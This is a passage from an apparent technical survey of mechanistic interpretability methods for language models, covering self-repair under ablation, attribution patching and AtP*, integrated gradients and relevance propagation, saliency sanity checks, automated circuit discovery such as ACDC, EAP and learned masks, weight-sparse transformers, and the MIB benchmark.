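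McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, and called it the Hydra effect. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 prompts about facts, and compared every later layer's direct effect on the most likely token before and after. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed much more after an earlier one was ablated. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the most likely token's logit, also lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer directly adds 1 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.3, so a researcher relying on ablation would underestimate the layer's direct effect by a factor of about three.

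Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. For example, if ablating a head reduces its direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

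Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. In some cases the logit rose after the ablation. No fixed correction would therefore recover a head's original contribution. They think ablation can still identify the most important nodes, because repair is usually incomplete and a few nodes matter far more than the rest. Ablation is less reliable for borderline nodes.

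### What causes the compensation

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair, in which a network compensates for a disabled part. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to work without them. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair.

Some of the compensation comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is amplified. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the remaining stream is amplified by 2%. The logit changes by

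0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

rather than by −0.5, although no other node has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as only a rough indication. The problem is often worse with zero ablation, which can strongly change the size of the stream. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

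Another part comes from later nodes that partly cancel earlier ones. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ between prompts; for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens.

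The backup name movers may also do more than back up other heads. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads move names on more general text even when nothing has been ablated. They also start moving names on the indirect-object task when given the residual stream that the name movers read. The researchers speculatively suggest that several heads can do the same job and the earliest one usually signals that the job is done. This would not apply to every head, since other heads did not seem to compensate for ablated previous-token and induction heads.

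Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later nodes switch on only when an earlier signal is lost or respond to it in the same way all the time. They asked four models to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that account for more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons' activations step by step from their value on a true statement to their value on a false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each of 81 later nodes contributed at each step. The contributions of 68 nodes changed roughly in proportion to the intervention, whereas a node that switches on after a loss should stay at its usual level until some threshold. Of these 68 nodes, 52 opposed the earlier neurons' signal, and their opposition weakened when the signal did.

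On this view, most of the apparent repair is already present in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, since the backup heads contributed 0.57 before any ablation and their contribution grew gradually as more name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues also found the proportional pattern in seven of the ten indirect-object heads they could test. However, their main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer, and they chose the 81 nodes for having output weights that promote or suppress words about truth. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the mix of causes probably depends on the task and the ablated node.

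Gong and colleagues use self-repair to find backup nodes. They measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already ablated, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To use the procedure, researchers must already know the primary nodes. In a broader test with twelve sets of ablated heads, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head contributed to the repair.

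## Estimating effects with gradients and relevance rules

Exact patching takes one forward pass per node. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70B version of Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position as a separate node. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts. A single backward pass can give a rough estimate of the effect of patching each node.

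### Attribution patching

The estimate treats a patch as a small change. Let m(a) be the value of the metric when a node has activation a and later nodes respond as they normally would. Replacing a with a′, the node's activation on another prompt, has an effect of approximately

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

where ∂m/∂a is the gradient of the metric at a. This is a first-order approximation, which means that it follows the tangent at a instead of the curve itself. If the activation is 2 on one prompt and 5 on the other, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.2. For a head's output or any other vector, the program does this for each entry and adds up the results.

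Nanda introduced the method under that name in *Attribution Patching*. It takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients. Directly patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching does the same job with the compute of about four forward passes, which makes it about 30,000 times faster.

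The gradient has to come from the run that the patch would alter. Nanda restores clean activations in a corrupted run and so takes gradients on the corrupted prompt, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse. In both cases the gradient includes every route from the node to the metric, so the score estimates the node's total effect. Scores can be added within a layer, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Adding scores across layers would double-count effects, because an early node's score already includes its effects through later nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy apply the same approximation to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

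When there is no second prompt, researchers can replace the node's activation with zero. The score then becomes a × ∂m/∂a, or gradient times activation, and estimates how much this replacement would lower the metric.

The metric doesn't have to be a logit. If it is a neuron's activation n, and the nodes are the input tokens, the same formula shows which words drive the neuron. Token i, with embedding eᵢ, gets the score

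eᵢ · ∂n/∂eᵢ

For the imaginary city neuron from earlier and the sentence "They flew to Phoenix", a backward pass starting at the neuron might give scores of 0.1 for "They", 3.2 for "flew", 0.9 for "to" and 1.8 for "Phoenix", which would suggest that "flew" matters most. This takes one backward pass, whereas Foote and colleagues had to run the model again for each token they replaced. A ReLU neuron that is off has a gradient of zero, so in that case it is better to attribute the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU.

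Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for the outputs of attention heads, for the heads' queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Nanda suggests that, because of normalisation, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream, so replacing the whole stream is too large a change for a linear estimate to be accurate. The first MLP block works much like a second embedding table in this model, so its outputs for two different names are more like separate table entries than points on a smooth curve.

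### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can also be exactly right at one point and useless for the question. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a function's output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. When x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, entirely because of x. The function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the attribution is (2 − 0) × 0 = 0. Using the gradient at the baseline instead gives (2 − 0) × 1 = 2, which is twice the real change.

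Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over the whole route from the baseline to the input. For a function F with several inputs, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to the i-th input is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

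A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. In the example, five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions to all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). A researcher can therefore check whether they used enough points by comparing the sum with the actual difference in output, and add more if the two disagree. Completeness also lets researchers read the scores as shares of the total. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of one prediction and all other pairs for −3%.

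The scores depend on the baseline, however. If the baseline in the example were 1 instead of 0, the output would be the same at the baseline and at the input, so x would get an attribution of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no content and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. For text they use an embedding of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real token. They justify this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. With this baseline, they found that a network for classifying questions sensibly relied on "how many" to recognise questions with numerical answers, but also relied on the irrelevant name "charles" to recognise yes-or-no questions.

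Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0), and the input is (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of this increase to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley-Shubik, another complete method, changes the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*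 (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave new sets of conditions that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

A baseline is easier to choose for nodes inside a network. When researchers have a matched pair of prompts, they can move a node's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. The baseline is an activation that the model actually produces, and the result estimates the effect of a particular patch. This takes more computation than attribution patching, which needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, and so ten backward passes.

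### AtP* and the nodes that gradients miss

A researcher can catch a false positive by actually patching the node, which takes one more run. A false negative is worse because researchers don't check nodes with low scores. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives and developed a method called AtP* that includes a fix for each.

The first cause is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and its raw score for the first is 6 points higher than for the second. The first position's weight is then 0.998. A patch to the query that lowers the difference by 8 points, to −2, would reduce the weight to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the gradient at the original weight is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. The estimate makes the query look irrelevant, although patching it would move most of the head's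 attention to the second position.

The fix is to calculate the change in attention weights exactly. The program computes new attention weights from the patched query and the original keys, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. It does the same for patched keys. It still uses a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less extra compute than two forward passes.

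The second cause is cancellation. A node may raise the metric directly and lower it through later nodes, as often happens in self-repair. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

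AtP* counters the cancellation by running one extra backward pass for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. In the example, zeroing the gradient through the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00. The method averages the absolute values of the estimates, so this large one keeps the node from being missed.

Three neurons in Pythia-12B improved most from this repair. If cancellation had hidden them, their direct effects should be large relative to their total effects. Their ratios of direct to total effect were 12.2, 5.35 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes that have a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well, but the third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

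Kramár and colleagues then measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the nodes with the largest real effects, including the passes used to check candidates. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching did better than all the alternatives, such as patching random groups of nodes and working out which members mattered. The two repairs improved it further, mainly for queries and keys. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages than on carefully matched prompts.

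Cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs removes much of the problem. For many pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend repairing only the attention step when scoring attention nodes, and using plain attribution patching when scoring neurons. They suggest the full AtP* for a single pair.

Even then, the method may miss nodes that matter. As a check, the researchers patch random subsets of the nodes with low scores. If subsets that include a given node change the metric about as much as subsets that leave it out, the node's own effect is probably small. A statistical test uses these comparisons to set an upper limit on the effect of any node the method missed. The study tested only whether the scores ranked nodes correctly, so an AtP* score is better evidence that a node matters than of how much it matters.

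### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output in one pass, but with different rules. It treats the output's value as the total relevance, then divides each node's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. The total is supposed to stay the same from layer to layer. For example, if a node has a relevance of 3 and its value is the sum of contributions of 4, 1 and 1, its inputs receive 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

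LRP began as a way to score pixels in image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the relevance between any two neurons, stopping partway through the network because the aim was to rank attention heads. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that some early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the MLP blocks. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published a version called AttnLRP in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a form of AttnLRP that needs only one backward pass, because each score is the input multiplied by a modified gradient.

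Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put such a modified gradient into the attribution patching formula. The score of a node is still the difference between its two activations multiplied by a coefficient, but the coefficient now comes from LRP. In linear layers, their rule is the same as the ordinary gradient. The others work by treating part of a calculation as a constant during the backward pass:

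| Component | What it computes | What the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the stream by a measure of its size | Holds the divisor constant |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | Multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input | Holds the factor constant |
| Attention | Averages vectors from several positions using attention weights | Holds the weights constant |
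| Multiplicative gate | Multiplies two quantities together | Gives each quantity half of the gradient |

The rule for activation functions replaces the slope at one point with an average slope. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gives −0.16 for an input of −1 and 0 for an input of 0. Its slope at −1 is −0.08, so a very small increase in the input lowers the output, but an increase of 1 raises it by 0.16. The rule holds the factor constant, which gives a coefficient of 0.16, the average slope between −1 and 0. The rule improves on the gradient only for smooth functions. For ReLU, the factor is either 0 or 1, so the rule gives the same result as the ordinary gradient and would still assign nothing to x in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues.

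The rule for gates prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times activation gives each input a score of 6, for a total of 12, but the output is 6. Halving the gradient gives each input a score of 3, so the scores add up to the output.

Freezing the attention weights has a more serious side effect, because a node then gets credit for what a head copies but not for changing where the head attends. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so this rule would miss much of their effect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the rule but did not use it in their experiments. Arora and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B.

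### How closely the scores match real patches

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with real patches on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, where the second prompt in each pair swapped the two names. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects, rounded to two decimal places. "AtP" is plain attribution patching, without the repairs in AtP*.

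| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
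| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons. The difference was largest for MLP outputs, where attribution patching was close to useless in GPT-2 large. For attention outputs, attribution patching did well in most models and RelP added little.

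The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, are the most worrying. RelP's correlations there are between 0.55 and 0.62, which is good enough for a shortlist but not for a reliable ranking. We can't tell from one model whether size is the reason, so it would be useful to repeat the test on larger models.

The comparison may also overstate RelP's advantage over attribution patching. The nodes were residual streams and the outputs of whole layers, and Nanda had already reported that attribution patching gave poor estimates for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Kramár and colleagues expect it to do better on smaller nodes, such as single heads and neurons. Nanda had also suggested holding the normalisation divisor constant, which is one of RelP's rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test that change alone, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from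 it.

Arora and colleagues, who independently developed much the same method, provide better evidence for single neurons. They used RelP and integrated gradients to pick the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for subject-verb agreement. For the same number of neurons, those chosen by RelP accounted for more of the model's behaviour, and RelP needed only one backward pass instead of ten. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well on learned features in Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues also report that RelP did best of the attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tests for finding circuits.

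Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP, unlike integrated gradients, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same output for every possible input, because its rules depend on how each network is built. This theoretical weakness is a serious objection when researchers want to know which words in the input matter. It matters less when they trace circuits, because they want to know how a particular network does the calculation. But researchers still have to choose the rules for each model design, and different choices can give different scores.

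### Randomisation tests and impossibility theorems

Two more general objections come from research on attribution to inputs, mostly pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular methods for making saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its score, depend on the model at all. One test compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same network with random weights. The other compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Maps that explain what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

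Some methods' maps barely changed. Guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, was among the least sensitive methods. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed, although numerical measures of similarity sometimes showed differences between maps that looked alike.

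Plain gradients did better than gradient times input. In an example in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the plain gradient map changed greatly as the researchers randomised more layers, but the gradient-times-input map still showed the outline of a bird throughout. Multiplying by the pixel values presumably puts the picture back into the map. Gradient times activation could mislead in the same way, because a node with a very large activation gets a large score from almost any gradient. Using the difference in activation between two prompts reduces this risk, because whatever the prompts have in common cancels out.

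The results of these tests depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and it passed the test because its map for a random network was clearly different. When a picture has a single object in the middle, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may look alike simply because both highlight that object.

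A method that fails this test on one kind of data should not be used on that data to study what the network learned in training or to debug the network. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. For scores on internal nodes, comparing them with the results of real patches is the more demanding test, since it checks the size of the effects as well as whether they depend on the model.

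The second objection applies even to methods that pass. Consider two functions of one input, x/2 and 2.5x − x². Both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must therefore give x an attribution of 1 in both. But at x = 2, a small increase in x raises the first function and lowers the second, so we cannot tell from the attribution which way the output will move.

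In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result about attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages over subsets of inputs. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds when an input changes.

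The theorems show that these attributions alone are not a reliable general guide to what would happen if an input were higher or lower, or to whether the model relies on a particular input at all. Such guesses may be right on some models, and the plain gradient still describes the effect of very small changes. Researchers can also use the scores to shortlist nodes for a specified patch, because running the model with that patch shows whether the estimate was right.

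## Searching for the nodes and edges behind a behaviour

Patching and attribution score each node separately, so they do not show which nodes and connections are together enough to produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues needed a long series of manual experiments to find such a set for identifying indirect objects. Several methods now automate this work. They search a graph of the model's components for a small subgraph that still produces the behaviour after everything else is ablated.

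### The graph and its score

The researcher first decides how finely to divide the model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divide GPT-2 small into attention heads and MLP blocks, and treat each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. The residual stream links each component to every later one, which gives about 32,000 edges. To ablate an edge, they replace the sender's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, but only in the input to that edge's receiver, as in path patching. Researchers can't test every possible subgraph, because each edge can be in or out of the circuit, which gives 2 to the power of 32,000 combinations.

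To score a subgraph, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define its faithfulness as

(circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

The three terms are values of a metric such as the logit difference. "Full" is the intact model, and "empty" is the model with every edge ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, −2 in the empty model, and 2.5 when only the circuit's edges are intact. The faithfulness is (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75. Dividing 2.5 by 4 would give 0.63, because it leaves out how strongly the corrupted activations favour the wrong answer.

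Faithfulness can exceed 1. In the indirect-object task, for example, a circuit that omits the negative name movers may score the correct name further above the incorrect one than the full model does.

### ACDC

The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues propose, ACDC (for Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output, as researchers do by hand:

1. Start with the full graph. Choose prompts that show the behaviour, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold.
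2. Visit the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, ablate one incoming edge and measure how far the model's predictions are from those of the full model.
4. If ablating the edge increased this distance by less than the threshold, leave it out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for every other edge. The edges that remain are the circuit.

The distance is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A search that instead maximises the logit difference can return a circuit that does the task better than the model does, which makes the circuit a poor description of the model.

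The best-known test of ACDC uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Other researchers had already traced this behaviour by hand, and Conmy and colleagues represent that manual circuit with 262 edges. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they included all five types of component in that circuit, but they made up only 26% of its edges. The missing edges may not matter much, because the count of 262 links every member of one group of components to every member of the next, and many of those links probably have little effect.

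ACDC's performance depends on the metric and the type of ablation, so the result is less robust than it sounds. That run used a different metric, the difference in probability between correct and incorrect numbers, and a single threshold. Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and summarised the agreement with the manual circuit in one score, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 with the KL divergence but 0.461 with the probability difference. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it set activations to zero, but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 when it used corrupted activations.

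On the indirect-object task, ACDC found nine heads in eight minutes on one GPU, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had reported. It missed the negative name movers. Lowering the threshold recovered them, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included many heads outside the 26.

### How a greedy search loses a backup

ACDC never reconsiders an edge it has dropped, which causes trouble when two nodes can do the same job. Suppose x and y are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later node computes

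1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

This is an OR pair like the one described earlier. If ACDC tries x first, the search goes as follows:

- With both edges intact, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.
- With x ablated, it is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. Nothing has changed, so ACDC drops x.
- With y ablated as well, it is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so ACDC keeps y.

If ACDC had tried y first, it would have kept x instead. Either one-node circuit has a faithfulness of (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1, so the score doesn't show that half of the mechanism is missing. Conmy and colleagues built this case into a one-layer transformer, and ACDC kept only one of the two heads. A gradient-based method kept neither, because the ReLU is off when both heads are on, so its gradient is zero.

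Searches probably lose backups often in language models, given how common self-repair is.

### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all the edges at once with the attribution patching formula, using the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input.

The researcher then turns the scores into a circuit. The simplest way is to keep a fixed number of edges with the largest absolute scores. Some of these edges may have no route to the output, so another way is to grow the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered the manual circuits better, on average across their tasks, than ACDC and the other methods they compared.

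However, agreement with a manual circuit is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manual indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the task with years reached only 51%. One likely reason is that a circuit can contain nearly all the right heads but lack an edge that carries information between them.

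EAP-IG, the version of EAP with integrated gradients, typically uses five points between the embeddings of the two prompts. On subject-verb agreement, the EAP circuit with about 250 edges overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did. But the EAP circuit had poor faithfulness, while the other two had good faithfulness.

A slower variant moves the activations of each layer in turn, instead of the embeddings. With five steps, it takes about 160 passes in a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about five for the embedding version. Both need far less compute than testing tens of thousands of edges separately.

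### Learning which edges to keep

EAP judges each edge as if the others stayed intact, but a circuit search removes thousands of edges together. Learned masks take this into account. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the receiver reads the sender's original output, at 0 it reads the corrupted output, and in between it reads a mixture. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

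(distance from the full model's predictions) + λ × (sum of the masks)

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applied a method of this kind to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, using 32 H100 GPUs. The paper reports that EAP is faster on small datasets and suggests running it first to narrow the search. Even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret in full.

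Masks do not solve the problem of backups, because dropping one of two redundant edges lowers the penalty. In Conmy and colleagues' two-head test, the mask method kept one head along with several nodes that did nothing. Masks are also flexible enough to partly create a behaviour that the network lacks. When the researchers shuffled a network's weights so that it could no longer do the task, the mask method could still partly recreate the original behaviour by choosing which parts to ablate, especially with zero ablation. Any mask search is therefore worth running on a shuffled network as a control.

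### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model to have small circuits, instead of searching for a small circuit in an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

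The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that performed well enough when every other node was fixed at its average over the training data. Their nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Each edge is a single nonzero weight, so their edge counts are not comparable with ACDC's.

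On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights nonzero) that predicted the training text equally well. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the tasks, which showed that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The clearest example closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

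1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote. A second neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final position attends to the opening quote. It copies the second neuron's signal to the final position, where a positive value promotes the double quote and a negative value promotes the single one.

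The head's query appears to be constant, so the head attends to an opening quote whatever the current token is. Fixing the query at a constant value across the whole training distribution raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for zeroing it. But this circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges between the rest of the network and the two neurons and the head's two channels, so the explanation covers the task but not everything these nodes do.

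A second circuit provides more persuasive evidence because it led to a correct prediction about a failure. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. The same number of open brackets produces a lower average in a longer text, so two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

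Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They explained only three circuits by hand. They picked these because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

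They also made a first attempt to apply the method to an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This shows that the two models share some usable information about quotes, but it is still far from a full circuit for the dense model.

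More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike in dense models.

### Which search methods lead

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare search methods on the same models and prompts. Its circuit track has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B.

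Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The benchmark computes their faithfulness and reports two scores:

- CPR is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. It rewards finding edges that help the model give the correct answer.
- CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. It rewards reproducing the model's behaviour, including the parts that work against the correct answer.

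Suppose a random circuit's faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit contains half of the model's edges, then rises steadily to 1 when it contains all of them. The distance between faithfulness and 1 is 1 over the first half of the range and averages 0.5 over the second half, so CMD is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The random circuits in the benchmark have CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75.

A good CMD is weak evidence that a method finds circuits small enough to understand, because circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the score. In a graph of 32,000 edges, 1% is 320 edges, which is more than most people could interpret. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's behaviour at 1% of the edges and all of it from 2% upwards would still get an excellent CMD of 0.015.

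*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight circuit-search methods. One entry, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), starts from EAP-IG scores but selects edges differently. It recalculates the scores on resampled prompts and discards edges whose sign is unstable. It then reserves part of the circuit for the strongest positive edges and fills the rest by score magnitude. In the table, "stable edges" is this method, "EAP-IG" is the version that uses embeddings, and a dash means there is no score.

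| Task and model | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG | CMD, stable edges | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, stable edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
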